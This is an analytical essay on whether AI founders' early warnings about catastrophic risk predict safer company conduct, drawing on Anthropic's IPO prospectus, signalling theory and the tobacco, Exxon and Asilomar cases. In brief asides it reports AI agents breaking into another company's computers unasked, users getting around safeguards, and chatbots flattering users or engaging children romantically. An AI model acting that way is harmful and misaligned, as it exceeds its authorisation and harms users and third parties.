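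Lawyers write long lists of risks to protect the company. Under American securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A specific warning makes such a case much harder to win. If Anthropic's shares collapse after one of its models attacks a hospital, the company can reply that it warned buyers about this kind of event.

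This protection has a limit, because a company can't safely describe a known event as a possibility. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $100 million over charges that it had told investors users' data might be misused when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused some. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from such cases. They write that people "have been and may in the future again" be able to get around its safeguards. The clauses about the past are better evidence than the warnings about the future, because the company would have had a good legal reason not to invent them and a strong commercial reason to leave them out if it could.

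Speaking candidly can also carry legal risk. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". The eight states that sued OpenAI in October had already cited its founding promises against it. A founder who wrote about extinction in 2015 risked only some ridicule, but today a lawyer would advise the same founder to think carefully before publishing.

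That may help to explain the wording of Anthropic's main warning. It says that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose existential risks without proper safeguards. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks it considerably understates the danger. He complains that, to sound like a normal business, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and understates its willingness to pay for safety.

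Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, Mowshowitz compares it with its own founders, and each is right on those terms. No large company had previously told buyers of its shares that its product might endanger humanity. But someone who read only that sentence in the prospectus would think extinction was a worry some people had mentioned, and wouldn't guess that the chief executive puts the chance of it at 10% or more.

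### Votes and duties

Zuckerberg controlled about 57% of Facebook's votes when it filed to go public, through shares carrying ten votes each and agreements that let him vote other people's shares. In an early comment on the prospectus, the SEC (2012) asked Facebook to say on the cover that he could choose his own successor and to explain there what being a "controlled company" meant. Stock exchanges use that term for a company in which one person or group has more than half the votes, and they exempt such companies from some rules about independent directors.

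Anthropic is a controlled company too, because of its founders' single share, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust's role makes much difference for now, because he concludes that the founders will run the company more or less indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trustees. The Trust would take charge only once enough founders had left, and he thinks it looks like a body for sound corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

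Anthropic has given its employees a new role in this by creating a class of shares for staff other than the founders. These shares carry no financial rights and give staff a vote only on certain limited matters. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, and since November most of them have presumably also held publicly traded shares. If the fears that Axios reported are widespread, employees might use their vote to support caution, but they might also do what OpenAI's staff did.

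Facebook never had anything like Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so people harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million worth is about 20,600 shares, which a charity or a worried former employee could afford. Going public has therefore made the duty easier to enforce than it was when a few large investors owned the company. Winning would still be difficult, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict.

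| | Facebook, February 2012 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | "To make the world more open and connected" | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Harms to the public | Mainly loss of privacy | Existential risk, weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated power |
| Risk factors | About 15,600 words | About 69,800 words |
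| Founders' votes | About 57%, held by one person | 50.1%, shared by seven, but a trust elects most directors |
| Enforceable duty | None in its charter, though a federal privacy order was pending | To balance profit with the public interest, enforceable only by shareholders |

As Facebook's entry in the last row shows, the Federal Trade Commission was finalising a privacy settlement with the company when it sold its shares. The Commission later enforced the settlement with a large penalty. In that narrow sense, Facebook faced a firmer obligation then than Anthropic does now. The obligation came from a regulator, and Facebook's founder hadn't asked for it.

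### How investors reacted

The warnings didn't put investors off. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, with the company itself selling all the extra shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed just above $97, 17% more than buyers had paid, on a day when American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

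Shareholders have no financial reason to care about extinction, because no other investment would be worth anything afterwards either, so it would be a mistake to conclude that investors had studied the danger and found it small. They do care about slower growth, and the prospectus gives them some reassurance about that. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but that any other pacing measure must apply across the industry.

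Anthropic's contracts also push it towards growth. It has promised to spend roughly $750 billion on computing, by Mills's figure, and some of the agreements require minimum payments whether or not customers want its product. Failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would take about eleven years to earn $750 billion, even if it had no other costs, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep rising steeply. With more than $200 billion in cash after the share sale, it could probably survive a slowdown of several months, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would be much harder to reconcile with its contracts.

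## What early risk statements can and cannot predict

The best argument for expecting less harm from founders who warned early is that a warning made while a company is still small has effects that don't depend on the founders' willpower. People who share the fear apply for jobs there and write rules while they are still easy to follow. Outsiders get a published standard to hold the company to, and nobody at the company can later claim that the danger had never occurred to them.

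Some evidence supports each part of this. Worried recruits probably explain much of the difference between Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had a rule about biological weapons before it had a model that might trigger the rule, whereas Facebook hired most of its Burmese-speaking reviewers after the killings in Myanmar. Wang and colleagues could score AI companies on the promises they had made to the White House, and eight state governments could quote OpenAI's founding promises in court. Sam Altman had warned of an AI disaster for a decade, so he couldn't dismiss the idea as crazy, as Mark Zuckerberg could in 2016 when people suggested that his product had affected an election.

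The argument is weaker for a company's later behaviour. A rule that was easy to write in 2023 may cost billions to keep in 2026, and the people who wrote it can change it. Cautious employees can resign, or they can stay and help a fast-moving company look careful. So an early warning may predict a company's habits fairly well but be a rather poor guide to how it behaves under heavy pressure.

### Incentives that don't depend on the founder

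Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think how a company makes money matters much more than its founder's outlook. In Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, they trace social media's harms to five features that AI products share, none of which requires a careless founder. Advertising pays for the service, so the company wants people's attention. Advertisers pay more for precise targeting, so the company collects personal data. Its software spreads whatever people are likely to click on and share. Users find it hard to leave because their friends and photographs are there. A few companies come to dominate the market and treat everyone worse.

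Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2024, so we can already check parts of their forecast. ChatGPT now carries advertising, as they expected, but OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them out of the answers, where they thought ads would do the most damage. Some users mourned GPT-4o, which fits their prediction that attachment to a chatbot would make people reluctant to switch. No monopoly has formed. Several companies were still competing closely at the end of 2026, which created a different problem because developers give competition as their reason for loosening their promises to pause.

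One reply is that founders choose part of the structure. When Anthropic was worth $183 billion, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A company like that has little to gain from keeping a lonely teenager talking. But it's unclear whether fear of AI influenced the choice to sell to businesses, because they may simply have been better customers. A stronger reply is that xAI sells to much the same market as Anthropic and takes far fewer precautions. So incentives leave founders some room, but on pausing, where founders' fears and their companies' incentives conflicted for years, founders mostly followed the incentives.

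Schneier and Sanders write that "it's not too late" with AI, because this time everybody knows what is coming. They expect governments rather than companies to act on that knowledge, by enforcing competition law, limiting advertising, making it easier for users to take their data elsewhere, and perhaps building publicly owned AI.

### Attention to distant dangers

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, objects to the warnings even if the founders mean them. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, she argued in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that his alarm distracted people from more pressing threats. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her longer argument, that AI systems already harm low-paid workers, disabled people and others with little power. She says that if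 governments wait for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", they are treating the earlier victims as unimportant.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint about the warnings of September 2026. She told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while armies were already using AI to kill (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

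Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument premise by premise. It holds that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and draws legislators' attention to future risks, so that present harms are neglected. They found little evidence that such talk has these effects. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. It is fair to ask for evidence of cause, though Risto Uuk isn't neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute.

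Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to easily distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, but didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought these harms much more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found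 no such drop.

Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In one encouraging case, California passed laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, so legislators can evidently deal with both.

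Whittaker's argument is more convincing when applied to what happens inside the companies. OpenAI missed ChatGPT's flattery partly because its testing focused mostly on malicious users. But Meta's founder thought the fear of extinction was overblown, and his company allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, so a company can neglect its ordinary users even when it isn't distracted by a distant catastrophe.

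Some dangers that once seemed distant are also now present. In 2023 Scientific American accused AI laboratories of directing regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". By the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into another company's computers without anyone asking them to. That incident was real, though far less severe than extinction.

### Fear as marketing

Other critics doubt the founders' motives. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". The idea is that calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power to customers and investors.

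In June 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a confidential filing to sell shares, both were talking about a possible slowdown. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, said this looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI. On his account, the companies were advertising their sense of responsibility more than their product.

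Some warnings came early or in private, which counts against the theory that founders talk about AI risk to sell AI. Shane Legg had nothing to sell when he gave his estimates to a small website in 2011, and Altman repeated his fears to Elon Musk in private emails. If fear helped sell AI, more of the people selling it would presumably use it. But Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have played down the idea that AI might kill everyone, as Zuckerberg did for years, and their companies have as much to gain from excitement about AI as Anthropic has.

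Some of the harshest critics of the warnings think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Dario Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had strengthened opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei answered that the dislike came mainly from "a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to deliver benefits such as cures for cancer before people changed their minds. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says.

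Marcus's version is more convincing, because a sincere founder can still choose when to speak and how forcefully. Altman didn't mention extinction in a September 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age", but two years later he was among the executives describing alarming scenarios in public. His beliefs may have barely changed in between. We can therefore learn more from whether a founder warned at all, especially long ago, than from how alarming their latest essay is.

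A self-interested warning may also be true. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but should take seriously their claim that the technology is dangerous. Greer wants legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead. That is sensible advice about the danger, but it doesn't help much with predicting what the billionaires will do.

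### Fear as a way to shape the law

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Futurism reported that LeCun had accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it two years earlier. In November 2025, he said Anthropic was using a questionable study of an AI-driven cyberattack to shut out open models, which anyone can download and adapt, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

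Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $600 million would spend about 8%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would need, while most start-ups don't.

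Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave the company's fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointing out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. In the example, a start-up earning $400 million would then pay nothing. The exemption answers most of the complaint about start-ups, but a company would still start paying just as it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic.

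The record on SB 1047 also fits the capture theory badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although they could have afforded to comply with it more easily than anyone else. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, which a company that wanted heavy rules to burden its rivals would be unlikely to do.

Sacks has a better argument about delay. He told Kahn's readers, in effect, that a licensing agency would keep models waiting, as drivers wait at American licensing offices, while China carried on. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but AI requires billions of dollars' worth of computers and would therefore have fewer competitors than the restaurant business even without regulation.

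LeCun's deeper objection is about power. In a speech reproduced in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he told a United Nations audience that AI would soon supply most of what people read and learn. He argued that leaving this to a handful of companies would endanger democracy, and that restricting access on security grounds was like restricting the printing press in the 15th century. His argument about democracy is persuasive, but the comparison with printing is less so, because a press can't break into someone else's computers by itself. LeCun has interests here too, since he now runs his own AI company and promotes a project to train a shared open model.

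It may be impossible to separate principle from profit in this dispute. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally. Amodei could have both kinds of motive, believing what he says about the danger while also preferring the kind of law his company is best equipped to follow.

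### What a warning is worth as evidence

Two pieces of economic theory help show how much outsiders can learn from what a founder says. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis of cheap talk in 1982. In their model, one person knows something and another has to act on it. The two want slightly different things, and the first can send any message without penalty.

Suppose a danger can have any level from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the public wants to respond in exact proportion. A founder knows the true level but would like the response to be 0.1 stronger, because alarm brings attention or useful laws. The public can't rely on an exact figure, because the founder would always exaggerate it. But the founder can still honestly give a rough message, saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public then responds to the average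 danger in each range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the founder wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, and so gains nothing by switching messages. If the founder wanted the response to be stronger by 0.25 or more, even a rough message would carry no information.

A somewhat self-interested founder can tell us credibly that a danger is serious, but probably not whether its probability is 10% or 25%. Critics disagree about whether founders benefit from raising alarm, with Marcus thinking it helps their companies and Baker thinking it hurts them. If Baker is right, a founder's warning is more credible because it goes against the founder's interests.

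Michael Spence explained costly signals in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree, so a degree can reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful. The signal depends on that difference in difficulty. If a careless company could afford an expensive act just as easily as a careful one, the act is weak evidence that a company is careful.

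An early sacrifice can be much stronger evidence than a warning that a company would make a large sacrifice for safety, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 30 in every 100 AI companies would make such a sacrifice, and that 90% of them warn about the danger. Suppose that 60% of the other 70 also warn, because warning requires no sacrifice and helps with recruitment. Then 27 willing companies and 42 unwilling ones warn, so the chance that a company that warns is willing is 27/(27 + 42), or about 39%. Now suppose that 50% of the willing companies make a sacrifice early on, such as shelving a finished product, and only 10% of the unwilling ones do. That makes 15 willing companies and 7 unwilling ones, so the chance that a company that makes an early sacrifice is willing is 15/(15 + 7), or about 68%.

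| What outsiders see | Willing companies | Unwilling companies | Chance the company is willing (30% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| No warning | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A costly act | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| No costly act | 50% | 90% | 19% |

Silence is more informative than a warning in this example, because nearly every willing company gives a warning. The same isn't true of the social media founders of 2004, because hardly anybody had yet described the harms they didn't mention. Warnings also become less informative as they become more common. If 85% of the unwilling companies gave one, a warning would raise the chance that a company is willing only from 30% to 31%. This is a good reason to pay more attention to what founders said in 2011 or 2015 than to the agreement among chief executives in September 2026.

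Critics of the 2023 extinction statement wanted industry leaders to make a very large sacrifice. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of the research group fast.ai, argued that leaders who believed the danger was urgent should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The founders' usual reply is that less careful rivals would carry on. If even willing companies have a reason not to shut down, their failure to do so is weaker evidence that they are unwilling, which is why it lowers the figure in the table only to 19%.

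Several of Anthropic's decisions look like costly signals. The best of these is its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which lost it the government's business. Amodei also says the company gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but that refusal is better evidence of his views on China than of his willingness to slow down. Holding back Claude Mythos Preview brought Anthropic publicity as well as losses, so a less careful company might have done it too.

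Some evidence points the other way. Before the share sale, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted that Amodei feared takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres but let such countries invest in his company. It also noted that he wanted strong governance of AI companies but was reportedly planning a share sale that would weaken governance at Anthropic.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries over AI, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make the feared action difficult or impossible afterwards. These guarantees don't require outsiders to judge anyone's character. No AI founder has given one. OpenAI replaced its cap on profits, Anthropic's shareholders can change the rules of its trust, and Anthropic's new evaluators are there by invitation.

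*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking beyond a company's formal commitments to the signals it sends in its ordinary business. OpenAI sent such a signal when it refused chips to its Superalignment team, and people could learn more from that refusal than from the announcement of the 20% compute commitment.

These calculations all hold a company's willingness to make sacrifices constant. Anthropic was a small company when it kept its first chatbot from the public. It now has public shareholders and enormous computing contracts, so that decision is weaker evidence of what it would do today.

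### Why the two industries are hard to compare

Very few companies can be compared. The four AI developers whose founders warned early came first, second, third and seventh of nine in the AI Safety Index. If the order were random, they would do at least that well about 6% of the time (7 of 126 possible arrangements). That would be moderately strong evidence if the four were separate cases, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew out of the same small group of people. The top three also have far more money and staff than most of the others, which could explain their ranking.

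The AI founders had also watched what happened to social media, and so had the legislators, journalists and lawyers around them. Some of the AI companies' better behaviour may come from scrutiny by those groups rather than from the founders' beliefs.

OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist if their founders had not been afraid of AI, whereas Facebook would have existed whether or not Zuckerberg worried about its risks. A fair test therefore has to account for how the founders' fear affected the whole industry as well as how carefully each company behaves.

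Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two careless companies each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, for a combined risk of about 8%. A worried founder then starts a more careful company with a 2% chance, which raises the total to about 10%. The newcomer would have to persuade both rivals to cut their risk by a quarter, to 3% each, to bring the total back to about 8%. Amodei's "race to the top" might achieve that, but the careful company would need that much influence just to offset the risk it added.

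The business models also differ. Social media companies earned their money from advertisers, while most AI developers have so far earned theirs from subscriptions and business customers. This gives AI developers a commercial reason for some kinds of caution, because a bank that pays for an AI model will complain if it behaves erratically, whereas an advertiser rarely minds if a feed makes people anxious. The arrival of advertising in ChatGPT will therefore provide a better comparison with Facebook than anything before it.

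The last difference matters most for catastrophic risk, because there might be no second attempt after a catastrophe. Social media companies did harm repeatedly and on a scale they could survive, so they could apologise, change something and look at the results. Facebook took six years to respond properly in Myanmar and could still learn from it.

Outsiders also have almost nothing to measure before a catastrophe happens. A company with a 2% chance of causing one each year would get through ten years without one about 82% of the time. A company with a 0.1% chance would do so about 99% of the time. If neither had caused a catastrophe after a decade, outsiders could hardly tell which was safer.

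### Tobacco, Exxon and Asilomar

Older industries provide a few more cases, and two of them are discouraging. American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a study in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up a research committee with John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to spread doubt. They announced the committee in a newspaper advertisement that called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", a statement of responsibility that did almost nothing to bind them to act on it.

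Tobacco companies also made voluntary agreements about labels and marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company shows the industry knew these agreements didn't work. Companies liked them because they prevented binding rules and gave them access to ministers. The public learned this from internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* points out that the companies still withhold some documents.

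The US government sued the companies in 1999, and a judge ruled in 2006 that they had to publish corrections. According to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, the first corrections ran on television and in newspapers in November 2017, 63 years after the original advertisement.

A public warning can protect the company that gives it. American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, and manufacturers later argued in court that smokers had known the risk. The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus also protect the company.

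Exxon is a closer match for the AI companies in technical skill. Its scientists told its managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, and they were about as good as those of independent researchers. For much of that time, Exxon's leaders told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. The company denies that it misled anyone.

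Exxon and the tobacco companies show that a profitable company can keep selling a product it knows is dangerous. But they kept quiet about what they knew or cast doubt on it, so their example is more relevant to Meta's unpublished research than to founders who warned the public.

Asilomar is a better test of public warnings. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

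The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. They also described four levels of physical containment, according to *CRISPR as agent*. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels come from the same tradition.

Berg's group paused despite objections from some biologists. At an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale had argued that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk", as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. AI developers make much the same argument when they say that a slowdown would delay cures.

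Scientists could pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 more easily than founders can pause a company's work. Most worked at universities on public grants, and Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, didn't open until 1976. A scientist who paused for seven months might miss a discovery but wouldn't go bankrupt. The letter calling for the pause also named particular experiments, so colleagues could tell whether someone was breaking it. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' ideas into guidelines, and laboratories that ignored them risked losing their grants.

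Caution about recombinant DNA didn't ruin the field commercially. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) studied the Boston area, where local governments wrote their own rules for the technology after public arguments about safety. He concludes that these events helped the biotechnology industry operate there. Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. This is some evidence against the idea that the first place to regulate a technology will lose it, though Boston also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

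*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Individual scientists organised Asilomar, and governments organised the convention. The treaty had much greater legal weight but no system for checking that countries obeyed it. The Soviet Union gave up very little by joining and was secretly building an enormous germ weapons programme at the time.

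Nobody can say how much harm Asilomar prevented. The dangerous organisms that Berg's group feared never appeared, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as experiments proved safer than expected. The danger may never have existed, but the scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 could not have known that.
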